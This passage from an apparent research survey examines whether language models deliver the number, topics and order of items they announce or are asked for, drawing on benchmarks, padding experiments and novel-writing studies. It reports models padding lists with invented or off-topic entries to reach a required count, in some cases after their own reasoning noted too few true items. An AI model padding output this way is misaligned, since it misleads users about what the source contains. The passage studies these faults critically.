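2. **Find the promises.** A program searches for exact numerals near nouns such as "reasons", "steps" or "problems". A person then discards numbers that refer back to earlier text or count something other than points in the text.
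3. **Mark the items.** Two people, or a person and a model, mark where each promised item starts and ends. A program counts the marks.
4. **Settle nested lists.** Only items at the level of the promise count. If the second reason has three sub-points, it is still one reason.
5. **Settle repeats and merged points.** Two items that make the same claim count as one. Two claims that the text presents as a single item also count as one, but the tester records the alternative count.
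6. **Score number, topic and order separately.** A single verdict of "kept" or "broken" would hide which part went wrong.

A program should do the counting in step 3 because models are unreliable at it. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that models miscounted complete lists they had just written. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that models' performance depended on what they had to count, even when the lists were otherwise equivalent. A model judge might therefore count "steps" more accurately than "reasons", and the tester would mistake the judge's errors for the writer's.

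To find repeated items, a tester could adapt the procedure in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark in which models list everything in a category. The procedure splits the text into items, strips the bullets and numbers, and matches identical wording by rule. A model judges only the remaining cases, with instructions to accept alternative names and reject partial overlaps. *KnowledgeBerg* compares each item with a correct list, so the tester would have to change the procedure to compare the items with each other.

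People can judge reasonably well whether two items are the same if the question is simple. When two annotators for Kim and colleagues rated how far 100 pairs of main arguments overlapped, their agreement on a four-level scale was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.80 when the only options were substantial overlap or not. The arguments in each pair came from different essays, and padding within one list may be harder to judge, but the result supports asking only whether two items are the same.

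The number score is 1 if *K* = *N* and 0 otherwise, and its average over all the promises is the match rate for counts. For a roadmap, the topic score is the share of promised topics that the text covers, and the tester notes any unannounced sections separately. If the text covers *m* of the promised topics, with *m* at least 2, then

order score = (pairs of topics in the promised order) ÷ (*m*(*m* − 1)/2).

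The tester should sample several texts per prompt, because the same prompt doesn't always produce a list of the same length. When *Padding to k* sent 300 prompts to each model twice, the number of entries changed for 0.3 per cent of prompts with Gemma 4 31B and for 14.7 per cent with Mistral Large 3. A useful comparison also needs many promises. If a model keeps 95 per cent of 400 independent promises, the margin of error is about two percentage points. A tester would need about 2,200 promises from each source to distinguish true rates of 95 and 93 per cent with reasonable confidence. The tester should also report how often each source makes an exact promise.

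### The procedure applied to a short passage

This passage is constructed:

> The library should open on Sundays for three reasons, which this memo gives before turning to cost and then staffing. First, students need somewhere to work: (a) many share a bedroom, and (b) the college closes at weekends. Second, the staff have agreed to the shift, and the heating is on all weekend anyway. Third, students have no quiet place to study on Sundays. Two people would need to be on duty from ten until four. Their wages would come to about £9,000 a year.

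The search finds "three reasons" and may also find "Two people", which the tester discards because people aren't points in the text. The announced count is three. The delivered count depends on the rules:

| What the tester counts | Delivered count | "Three reasons" |
|---|---|---|
| Every list marker, including (a) and (b) | 5 | Broken |
| "First", "Second" and "Third" only | 3 | Kept |
| The same, with the repeated reason merged | 2 | Broken |
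| Separate claims, with the repeated reason merged | 3 | Kept |

By the rules above, the delivered count is two and the number score is 0, because the third reason repeats the first and the heating shares an item with the staff's agreement. A reader could reasonably count the heating as a separate reason, which would make three, so the tester should record that alternative count. A program that only looked for ordinal words would pass the memo. The tester has to fix the rules before reading the texts and apply the same ones to human writing. Otherwise, the choice of rules could easily produce the difference between human and model texts.

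The roadmap does better. The memo covers all three promised topics, so the roadmap's topic score is 1. But the memo puts staffing before cost, so only two of the three pairs of topics are in the promised order, and the order score is about 0.67.

### How promises fail

Journalists and commentators published the documented examples here because they were bad, so they show what can happen but not how often. They date from 2025, and newer versions of the models have since come out. Most involve spelling, which is unusually hard for models because they process tokens rather than letters. The other examples are constructed, because no documented case was at hand.

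One way an opening promise fails is that the text lists fewer items than it announced. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* (August 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked how many US states have an R in their names, answered 34 without listing them. When asked for the list, it gave 22 states, wrongly including Wyoming. This wasn't an unprompted promise, since the user had requested the number and the list came in a later reply, but it shows a model stating an exact number without a matching list.

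Lists can also fall short when nobody has stated a number. In *ChatGPT in Shambles* (apparently from early 2025), Marcus describes asking the free version of ChatGPT for a table of US states. The first table left out more than half. A longer one omitted Alaska, which returned only after ChatGPT had promised to include all 50. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that such omissions would happen even with unlimited space, because a model that lists items freely has no principled way to tell when the list is complete. An announced count of three supplies a stopping point, so lists with small announced counts may fail less often than a table of states. Testers should record cutoffs caused by an output limit separately, because the model might otherwise have finished the list.

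In one documented case, a model listed more items than it had announced. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the same Gizmodo writer that 40 states have an R. It ended its answer by announcing "the 10 states" without the letter T, which the writer had never mentioned, and then listed 27. The 10 may have come from subtracting the earlier 40 from 50 rather than from estimating the length of the list.

A list can reach its announced length by repeating or splitting an item, as two constructed examples show. In "Cycling to work has three benefits: it saves money, it keeps you fit, and it costs less than driving," the third benefit restates the first. A memo that promises three savings splits an item if it lists the electricity bill for the first half of the year, the electricity bill for the second half, and the gas bill. Both lists have three entries, so a simple count would record both promises as kept. If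 models tend to conform to the number they have announced, many of their failures may be of this kind.

A generated text can omit a section it promised. In a constructed example, the introduction to a report on a flood lists causes, costs and remedies as its topics. The report describes the causes and costs at length, then skips the remedies and closes with a paragraph thanking the emergency services. The conclusion may make the report look finished, so a reader who has forgotten the roadmap might not notice that the remedies are missing.

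**The text adds a section it didn't announce (documented for a list).** After its list of 22 states, Gemini 2.5 Flash added an unrequested second list, of states with more than one R. The equivalent in a longer document would be a section on insurance in the flood report that the roadmap didn't mention. This is usually a milder fault, since the reader still gets everything the roadmap promised, but it is a clear failure if the roadmap gave an exact number of sections.

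**Changed order (constructed example).** The flood report covers the costs before the causes, although its roadmap gave the opposite order. Readers may barely notice if the roadmap was one loose sentence, but "Section 2 explains the causes" would send them to the wrong section.

A section can cover something other than what its heading announces, and this has been documented for a list. Gemini's second list was supposed to contain states with multiple Rs, but five of its 21 entries were labeled "(1)", meaning one R, which contradicted the heading. One of those five was Washington, which has no R. A program that checked only whether the promised list existed would have missed these errors.

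About two months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, users found that ChatGPT could go wrong when asked whether any American football team's name doesn't end in S. The correct answer is no. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question*, describes a reply that began by saying there were two. It named the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, marked both as wrong, and started again several times. Eventually it announced two teams "for real this time" but listed three, all ending in S.

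The model could not delete its first "two", so it could only add corrections after it. A correction can also replace a right number with a wrong one. GPT-5 correctly told the Gizmodo writer that 21 states have an R in their names, but its list wrongly included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. When the writer questioned Minnesota, GPT-5 removed it and lowered the total to 20.

A correction should have its own scoring category. If a text includes "in fact there are only two" and then lists two items, the original promise is still broken, but the reader knows about the mistake. Models that reason before they answer may make such corrections out of the reader's sight. A tester who sees only the final answers could then record a higher match rate even if the models' first estimates were no more accurate.

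## Tests that ask for an exact number of items

In many experiments, a user or an output format sets the number of items in advance (a requested count). The request "Give three reasons to open the library on Sundays" puts "three" in the context before any of the reasons, just as a model's own "three reasons" does. The tester can also change the number to two or four, which is similar to the replacement test.

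A requested count is an imperfect substitute for an announced one because the model didn't choose it. A model that announces its own number can avoid one it would struggle to fill, while a user may ask for seven reasons when only two exist. Requests should therefore cause more padding (weak, duplicate or invented items added to reach the number). But developers also train models to do what users ask, so a model may follow a user's number more closely than its own. A list of the right length also isn't evidence that the model planned the number in advance, since the user supplied it.

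### Asking for more items than a document contains

Padding is easiest to measure when a document contains a known number of items. *Padding to k* uses 558 short documents from nine annotated collections and asks models to list, for example, all the requests in an email, the medications in a case report or the people named in a Wikipedia sentence. Each document contains 0 to 6 true items, and the prompt asks for 1, 3 or 5. When the prompt asks for more items than the document contains, the model can return a shorter list, say that items are missing, or pad the list.

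One email makes a single request, for an estimate of how much time the recipient will spend on certain matters. With a minimum of three items, Qwen3.5-9B returned that request, a sentence acknowledging that the estimate would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan". This example was not picked at random; it was chosen because it shows the pattern clearly.

The models had to reply in JSON, a text format for data, and each prompt included a template for the reply, called a schema. The number of items appeared either in prose, as in "Extract up to 3 requests from this document", or in the schema as a minimum or maximum. The model could ignore the number in most conditions, but in two of them the software enforced the minimum by blocking tokens that would end the list too early.

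The main results come from eight open-weight models (their developers publish the weights), ranging from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Olmo 3.1 32B. The table covers prompts that asked for *k* items, where *k* is 3 or 5, when the document had fewer than *k*.

| How the prompt stated the number | Lists with more entries than true items |
|---|---|
| At least *k*, in the schema, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | about 31% |
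| No number | 34.5% |
| At most *k*, in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to *k*", in prose | 42.7% |
| "Exactly *k*", in prose | 50.9% |
| At least *k*, enforced, with "N/A" as an allowed entry | 51.0% |
| At least *k*, in the schema | 55.4% |
| At least *k*, enforced | 90.1% |

Even with no number in the prompt, over a third of the lists were too long because models make ordinary extraction errors. The effect of an unenforced minimum is therefore the rise of 21 percentage points, not the full 55.4 per cent. A cleaner comparison, added after the experiment, keeps only the documents that a model got exactly right without a number. On these, a minimum in the schema led to padding in 35.2 per cent of lists and a maximum in only 5.0 per cent. A minimum also didn't lengthen lists when the document already had enough items. The padding therefore comes from the demand for missing items rather than from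 the mere presence of a number in the schema.

Asking for "up to *k*" items raised the share of lists that were too long, which is more surprising because a single item would satisfy the request. The same wording made lists shorter on average, mostly by cutting very long ones, so a study that reported only average length would have missed the padding.

### How closely lists follow the number

The share of lists with exactly *k* entries rose from 5.6 per cent with no number to 35.5 per cent with an unenforced minimum, so most lists still had a different length. Raising that minimum from 3 to 5 for the same document added 0.61 entries on average, a slope of about 0.3 in the terms of the replacement test. The slope was 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and a little over 0.2 for Olmo 3.1 32B.

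Other tasks give steeper slopes. *Padding to k* describes an experiment in which Yang (2026) told models how many errors a passage of learner English contained. When the stated number rose by four, from two below the true count to two above it, the counts reported by four GPT and Claude models rose by 82 to 94 per cent of that amount. The counts from Gemini models barely changed. With the synthetic pictures of Shi and colleagues, the slope was close to zero for two of the models. Conformity seems to depend heavily on the model and on how clearly the material determines what belongs on the list.

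Larger models were no less affected by an unenforced minimum. It added 0.62 entries to the lists of Qwen3.5-9B and 1.24 to those of the 27B version. Six more open-weight models, running on hosted services, also wrote longer lists under a minimum, and DeepSeek V3.2 added 2.39 entries, the most of any model. These results fit Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models follow their own stated lengths more closely. But size isn't the whole explanation, since Olmo 3.1 32B added only 0.26 entries.

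Some of this padding may not be a failure. If a prompt says "List all the requests" and its schema requires at least three, a model can't follow both instructions for an email with one request. The rule that "List all" takes priority was set before the main experiment, on the grounds that developers write a schema for a whole system before they see any particular document. That is reasonable for the schema conditions but less convincing for "exactly *k*" in prose, which replaced "List all", so a padded list arguably gave the user what the prompt asked for. The same defense doesn't apply when a model pads a list to reach a number it announced itself, because the prompt didn't require that number.

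Permission to return fewer items removed the effect on average, but models then left out 24.3 per cent of true items, compared with 17.0 per cent when given no number. A common automatic repair sends a list shorter than the minimum back to the model with an error message that repeats the requirement. This raised the share of these lists that were too long from 10.0 to 69.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0 to 78.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

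The study tested no proprietary models, and these may pad less. In *PhantomFill* (2026), which the study cites, Usman tested GPT-5.5 on inputs that contained no true items, with a schema that required some. The model invented content in only 3 of 20 trials.

### The right number of the wrong items

A list can have exactly the required number of entries and still be mostly wrong. In *Padding to k*, when the minimum was not enforced, about 63 per cent of the extra entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item the prompt asked for. Most of the rest were invented. Nearly half of all the extra entries passed a check that they appeared in the source. The list ending in "Thanks, Alan" would pass both that check and a check on its length, although only one of its three entries is a request.

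Many tests of instruction-following check only the form of a response. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) splits a text at its line breaks, counts the pieces and compares the total with the number of paragraphs the prompt allowed. Three paragraphs that all make the same point would pass if the prompt allowed three. The method can also fail a good answer, because a heading on its own line would count as a paragraph.

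Essays have no answer key, so a tester has to judge whether each reason is sound and distinct. In an experiment also described in *Padding to k*, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) asked models to recall 25 facts on topics where at most 10 existed. The models gave correct facts first, then invented ones, and then began to repeat themselves. If the same happens with lists of reasons, the last item is the best place to look for padding.

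### Whether models can count the items

Evidence from Qwen3.5-9B suggests that padding doesn't result from miscounting. When the model reasoned before answering, the share of lists that were too long under an unenforced minimum rose from 43–47 per cent to 81–83 per cent. A search for key phrases found that in 88 to 89 per cent of the padded answers, the model had already written in its reasoning that the document had too few items. Nobody read the reasoning by hand, so the exact share is uncertain.

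Miscounting could still break promises in other ways, for example if a model stops at two reasons because it has lost track. Four studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how well models count. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, report nearly perfect counting of short lists, while Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, report frequent errors. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* found that accuracy depends on what the items are. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, looked for the length at which each model stops counting correctly. Their methods differ a good deal:

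| Study | Models | Lists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5 and others | Up to 20 letters or words, after three solved examples | Qwen3.5 correct 78% of the time at 2B, 96% at 4B, 100% at 9B |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Seven older open-weight models | 3 to 15 common words, with no examples | 30% to 86% correct, depending on the model |
| *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | Cities, chemicals, emojis and three other types | Accuracy differs by 6 to 41 points between the easiest and hardest types |
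| Dai and Fan | 205 models | Identical symbols, in ever longer rows | Median limit of 50, highest 627 |

The models probably account for much of the difference between the first two studies. Qwen 2.5-14B counted 58 per cent of the lists of common words correctly, while Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller but newer model, got every short list right. List length can't explain the difference, because the two studies' ranges overlap. The solved examples in the prompts of Zhang and colleagues may also have helped, but neither study separates their effect from that of the model.

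The older models' accuracy did not fall steadily as lists grew. On one set of lists, Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time with ten items but only 5 per cent of the time with eleven, because it tended to replace an odd number with a nearby even one. For Llama 3.1-70B, 99 per cent of the wrong answers for common words were too low. A good score at one length is therefore weak evidence about the next length up, at least for these models.

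Ait Hou and colleagues also trained a probe, a small predictor that reads a property from a model's hidden states, to predict the true number of items. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still found the correct count in the hidden states 85 to 96 per cent of the time. A model may therefore be better at stopping a list in the right place than its answers to "how many?" suggest, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

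The WhatCounts experiment in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* changed the type of item in its lists while keeping their layout and length the same. Its headline result, a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the easiest and hardest types, applies only to o3. The gap was about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. With a tag around every item, DeepSeek-V3's gap fell to about 3 points, but o3's stayed at 41. Trouble finding the boundaries between items may therefore explain some of DeepSeek-V3's errors but can't explain o3's.

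Items that are easy to tell apart may be easier to count. All seven models in the study by Ait Hou and colleagues did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 points, although the strings took about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists. Identical symbols are the hardest to tell apart. In Dai and Fan's study, one frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. By that measure, whether the model passed a test with 20 items would depend on the separator.

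Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the longest row for which it gives the exact number more often than not. As rows grew longer, accuracy usually stayed close to perfect, then fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity was 89 and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Most of the capacities are well above 20 items, so they are compatible with the nearly perfect results of Zhang and colleagues. Beyond their capacity, the models often gave round numbers or missed by exactly 100.

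Reasoning didn't help the typical model with identical symbols. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change of zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a model can't make useful notes in this task because the symbols are all alike, so it can't match a note such as "that makes 40" to a place in the row.

A numbered list of reasons doesn't have this problem. Each label records the count so far, and the model only has to write "Third" after "Second" and compare it with the number it announced. Low counting capacities therefore say little about numbered lists. They matter more for bullets and for reasons spread through ordinary paragraphs, where nothing in the text records the running total. (A model may also have an internal signal of its distance from a target length, which intervention experiments can test.)

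A model that counts a list correctly may still fail to identify an item by its position. In lists of 20 letters or words, Qwen3.5-9B could name the item at a given position 84 per cent of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16 per cent of the time when it was counted from the end. A model that accurately announces "seven recommendations" could easily mean the wrong one when it later refers to "the second-to-last recommendation".

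### Current scores on count instructions

In 2023, chatbots struggled with even small requested counts. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT to continue texts for a set number of words, sentences or paragraphs. It wrote the right number of words 41 per cent of the time, the right number of sentences 38 per cent and the right number of paragraphs 69 per cent. Its success with words fell from above 60 per cent to about 40 per cent when the requested number rose from five to six. A version of GPT-2, a much older model, reached 64 per cent on words after training on the task, so the skill could be learned without a larger model.

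Models have improved considerably since then. IFEval, a benchmark from the same year, has 25 types of instruction that a program can check, including fixed numbers of bullets, paragraphs and sections. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeIF* that Gemini 2.5 Pro follows 92.8 per cent of IFEval's instructions and Seed-2.0-Pro 92.3 per cent. These are averages over all 25 types, so the score for bullets alone may be higher or lower.

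Models do worse on harder prompts. Wen and colleagues built a test of 1,000 prompts that combine several requirements, many of which apply to only part of the answer. Seed-2.0-Pro met 69.5 per cent of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 21.8 per cent of the prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 63.7 and 15.8 per cent.

Exact values were harder than limits:

| Model | Exact value ("exactly five") | One-sided limit ("at most five") |
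|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.0% | 70.8% |

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because many lengths satisfy "at most five" and only one satisfies "exactly five". The scores for exact values can't be used to estimate how often models write a different number of items than they announced, because they also cover requirements about words and sentences, and possibly yes-or-no requirements such as valid JSON, which the scheme treats as an exact value of one.

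In a different breakdown of the same test, Seed-2.0-Pro met 79.1 per cent of the requirements about structure, which include the number of list items and table rows, but 61.4 per cent of those about text length and the number of sentences or paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 73.8 and 55.5 per cent. Models can probably produce five bullets more reliably than five sentences because each bullet has a visible marker. But the structural category also covers features such as nesting depth, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test this explanation.

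Training on such requirements helps. Qwen3-8B's score for exact values rose from 28.2 to 52.8 per cent after Wen and colleagues trained it with a reward that gave partial credit for near misses. Reasoning seems to make less difference. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off, and found no consistent gain or loss from reasoning on requirements for the number of bullets, paragraphs, sentences or sections.

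All these tests can give full marks to a list of poor items. *ListQA* (2026) checks the content instead, using factual questions whose answers are lists of three to eight items. Every model scored higher on three-item answers than on longer ones, but the gap was usually only one to three percentage points. Within this range, a longer list isn't much harder to get right, as long as the question has that many correct answers.

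### What to expect from short and long promises

When a recent large model announces three to seven points, it should usually supply that many. It can count lists this short, the labels show the running total, and the model chose the number itself, presumably a plausible one. This is an inference from related tasks, and it may not hold when a model has to follow other instructions at the same time, given the low scores on prompts with many requirements. Smaller and older models are less reliable even on short lists.

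The more likely fault in a short list is a weak last item. If a model announces three reasons out of habit when only two exist, the results on requested counts suggest that it will often pad the list. A tester could check for padding by comparing the quality of the last item with the others, especially on topics with few good reasons.

A promise of fifty or more items is much riskier, and the risk depends on the kind of list. If the items come from a source, the model has to reproduce them without losing any. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on copying lists of numbers into code. On average, the code contained 63 per cent of the numbers from lists of 100, 16 per cent from lists of 300 and 7 per cent from lists of 500. No model copied a list of 300 or 500 perfectly, but gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers without error in every run. Newer models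 can do better on some material. GPT-6.1, for example, listed all 173 shapes in a picture.

If the model has to think of the items itself, it may run out. Few topics have fifty good reasons, and a writer may choose a round number like "fifty" because it sounds impressive. A memo could number its reasons for opening the library from 1 to 50 without skipping a label and still list the shortage of desks six times. Without labels, the list may also be the wrong length, because the median counting capacity in Dai and Fan's study is fifty, although varied items may be easier to count than identical symbols.

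For long lists, the safest approach is to add the number of items to the opening sentence last, as a human author would. The model first writes the items, then a program removes exact duplicates and counts the rest.

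## Tables of contents and outlines compared with the sections that follow

A table of contents sets the number of sections in a document, their topics, their order and, where entries are indented, which topics belong inside others. The text also has to follow it over a much longer span than an announced list length. A third reason usually appears within a hundred words or so of "three reasons", but in a report with ten sections of 500 words each, the last section starts 4,500 words after the contents page.

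Leaving out one section can also make the entries for other sections wrong. Suppose a model expands the library memo into a report whose contents page lists ten numbered sections, but the model leaves out section 4, on heating. If it numbers the remaining sections without a gap, every later entry on the contents page has the wrong number. A reader who turns to section 7 for staffing finds opening hours instead.

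Some tables of contents are much easier for a model to follow than others. "Background", "Discussion" and "Conclusion" suit almost any report, so, like "several reasons", they commit the model to little. A section called "Heating costs since 2023" needs particular facts, which the model may not have. As with counts, two models' match rates are comparable only if their headings are about equally specific.

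### How small failures accumulate

As an invented example, suppose a model delivers each promised section with probability 0.97, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it delivers all ten sections is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

A model that omits 3 per cent of the sections it lists would leave out at least one section in about a quarter of its ten-section reports. If each section also has three subsections, the table of contents has 40 entries, and the probability of writing all of them is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30. To complete 95 per cent of its ten-section reports, the model would have to write each listed section about 99.5 per cent of the time.

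Real failures probably aren't independent. A model that hits an output limit, for example, loses all the remaining sections at once. If the average stays at 3 per cent, such clustering leaves more reports complete, up to 97 per cent if every report has either all of its sections or none. The fewest reports are complete when no report loses more than one section. In that case 30 per cent lose one and 70 per cent are complete, so the 74 per cent figure is close to the worst case.

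A tester should report both the share of listed sections that appear and the share of reports that contain every listed section, since the same set of documents can score 97 per cent on the first measure and 74 per cent on the second.

### Plan following in generated novels

A model can include every heading listed in its table of contents and still not cover the topic a heading names. In a constructed example, the library report includes the listed section "Effects on other branches", but the section only repeats that students need desks. A program that compared the headings with the table of contents would not detect this.

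The most detailed scores for content come from Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write whole novels, using about 6,000 public-domain books. Other language models summarised each book's scenes and chapters, then the whole book. The training examples put these summaries before the text, as plans. Each plan therefore describes a book that already existed, much like a human author's contents page.

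After training, the model receives a user's request and writes a short preview of the book, a plan for the whole book, a plan for chapter 1 and then chapter 1. It then plans and writes the later chapters. This order lets an operator stop early if the first chapter is poor.

Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on 360 prompts and scored from 1 to 7 how closely each chapter followed its own plan. They converted the scores to percentages, with 1 as 0 per cent and 7 as 100 per cent. Chapter 1 averaged 73.1 per cent, or about 5.4 on the original scale. This figure is an average rating, not the percentage of first chapters that followed their plans or the percentage of planned events that a typical chapter contained.

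Chapter 2 averaged 65.4 per cent. The next few chapters stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent, and after that the scores fell unevenly. The lowest chapter average was 37.2 per cent, and the last chapter evaluated averaged 50.8 per cent.

The first two chapters aren't directly comparable, because the model derives the plan for chapter 1 straight from the plan for the book but produces the later chapter plans after it has written chapter 1. Zierstek and colleagues attribute the initial drop at least partly to this difference. That is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to have the model plan every chapter before writing any.

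They attribute the later decline to the plans losing influence as the text gets longer. The training format appears to put each later plan just before its chapter, so the distance between a plan and its chapter may not grow much. If so, the problem is the amount of text that comes before both of them. A contents page at the front of a book would probably be harder to follow, because it also gets further away with every chapter. (Books differ in length, so the averages for late chapters may also come from fewer books.)

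The preview is closer to an opening promise than the chapter plans are. It gives the reader a title, a summary of about 90 to 130 words and seven tags. Zierstek and colleagues scored how well each stage carried over what the one before it had specified:

| Type of story | Request to preview | Preview to book plan | Book plan to chapter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fiction | 93.7% | 54.2% | 39.2% |
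| Fan fiction | 86.0% | 28.1% | 31.1% |

The last column is hard to interpret because one chapter can't carry out the plan for a whole book. The middle column is more concerning, because a plan for the whole book has room for everything in the preview but leaves out much of it. The model is good at writing a preview that fits the request, but considerably worse at following that preview when it plans the book.

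A check of the headings would have missed all of this, because software forces the model to produce every component in a fixed order with fixed headers, whatever the model writes under them. Zierstek and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't yet follow its chapter plans well enough for reliable book-length writing. They compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only on the quality of first chapters, so the results don't show whether larger models follow plans better.

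### Scores for supplied plans and for outline quality

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) also score content in *LongEval*, but they give the models a plan instead of having them write one. They collected 166 human-written research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts, and had Qwen2.5-72B summarise each section in four or five sentences. The tested models then wrote new versions of the documents from these summaries. A judge model rated how well each new section followed its summary, and separate scores covered length, repetition and consistency. None of these scores measures whether the headings match.

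A good rating on this test shows that a model can expand a summary, which is easier than following an outline it wrote itself. The summaries are about a quarter as long as the original documents, so they give far more guidance than a table of contents. They also describe existing documents, so there is always material for each section, whereas a model that invents ten headings may not have something to write under each one.

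The third study, Song's *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026), tested seven writing procedures. Each was given an existing text and produced an outline, then a new long text. A judge model compared the outlines with the source and rated the quality of the new texts, but it did not score whether each new text followed its own outline. Song acknowledges this gap and says that the step from outline to text may add or lose material.

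Procedures whose outlines were more faithful to the source tended to produce more relevant and coherent texts, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 to 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones). A baseline that made a single call to the model, with no planning stage, was one of the clear exceptions. It had the worst overall score for outlines but came second on one scale of writing quality and first on the other.

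These rankings are weak evidence, because each procedure's writing average came from only nine texts and the same model wrote and judged them. Even with a larger sample, quality scores wouldn't measure how closely a text follows its outline, because a good essay may not follow its outline at all.

### When each procedure settles the promise

Whether a contents page matches the body depends a great deal on when the model has to write it. This table compares five procedures:

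| Procedure | What exists when the model writes the promise | Can the promise change later? |
|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted pass | The request and any opening words | No |
| Outline first, then the text | The outline | Only if a later step returns to it |
| Reasoning before the answer | Notes, an outline or a full draft | Yes, until the answer begins |
| One section at a time, with the outline supplied again | The outline, or every section if the promise comes last | Yes, if a program builds the contents page at the end |
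| Revision of the outline or introduction afterwards | The whole text | Yes |

A model that writes a document in one pass can copy each heading from the table of contents it has already written. But if there turns out to be nothing to write in a section, the model can't go back and delete the entry, just as it can't change a list length it has already announced.

### Outlining before writing

A written outline lets the model settle the structure before it starts on the prose. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tested whether this helps with length. They asked four models to answer questions in an exact number of words, once directly and once after planning the content and word count of each part. They calculated the error as

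|actual length − target length| ÷ target length.

When the models planned first, the error fell by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B, 5.3 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-70B, but rose by 2.1 for GPT-4o mini. Quality improved by a negligible 0.02 to 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

GPT-4o mini also had the plans furthest from the target when Yuan and colleagues added up the words planned for each part. With only four models, this may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a poor plan would be worse than none. The other three models' planned totals were very close to the target. Across the models, mistakes in counting words while writing contributed more to the final error than mistakes in the plans.

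The study doesn't show whether an outline helps a model write the sections it planned. It scored only the total length, so a model could skip one planned part, write too much in another and still get a perfect score. The answers were also short, probably about 100 to 300 words, and the models are now old.

Yuan and colleagues then built MARKERGEN, a method that adds two stages after the plan. The model first writes an answer that follows the plan, with little emphasis on length. If the length is wrong, the model rewrites the answer while a program counts the words and inserts the running total into the text. For a target of 200 words, the first markers come after words 100, 150 and 175. The model can try again if the length is still wrong.

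MARKERGEN was compared with a procedure that planned and wrote several answers and kept the one closest to the target length. On stories, MARKERGEN reduced the average error from 12.0 to 3.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 10.4 to 2.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the counter from that of rewriting, but it suggests that a later check can remove a good deal of the error that remains after planning alone.

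### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before answering can work out its points before it announces them. It might list three reasons for opening the library, drop the third because it repeats the first, and begin its answer with "two reasons". The announcement then matches what follows, as in a memo that a human author has revised.

Reasoning before the answer helps more if it includes a full draft, because the model then only has to describe text that already exists. With only a short plan, such as "I'll cover demand, costs and staffing", the model still commits itself before writing any of the sections, and the reader doesn't see it make that guess. For a long report, a full draft in the reasoning would roughly double the text the model has to write, so a short plan seems more likely.

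Song's study included a baseline in which the model was told to think step by step before writing. This baseline did slightly better than the plain single call on outlines and slightly worse on both scales of writing quality, though the differences in quality were much smaller than the variation between texts. The comparison of Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off also found no consistent effect on whether they produced the requested number of sections. It is plausible that reasoning makes a model's own contents page more accurate, but neither study tested this.

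### Writing one section at a time

In this procedure, a program prompts the model for each section in outline order and supplies that section's outline entry with the prompt. *LongEval* includes a version of it. Because the program decides which section comes next, the model can't reorder or skip sections. The entry is also recent in the context when the model writes the section, even if the report is already thousands of words long.

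Wu and colleagues note that models tend to treat each section as independent and repeat content across sections, which is why their benchmark includes a score for redundancy. In the library report, the sections on demand, benefits and recommendations might each explain that students need desks. All three headings would be present, but a strict tester would count some of the text under them as padding.

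A program that requires every planned section can also force the model to write one for which it has no material. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoided this in one example. The system, also called Nomad, explores a collection of documents, checks what it finds and writes reports. Before writing, it makes an outline that gives each section a title, a short description and a type, such as text, table, chart or timeline. In the example, which used United Nations and World Health Organization documents, the outline included a chart. When Nomad reached that section, it dropped the chart because its research hadn't produced enough explicit values to plot.

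Leaving out the chart was the right decision, although a simple score of how well the sections match the outline would count it as a failure. In the results on padded lists, models often invented entries to meet a required minimum. This suggests that the model might have invented a chart if the software had required one, and that an outline is safer when the model can decline a section.

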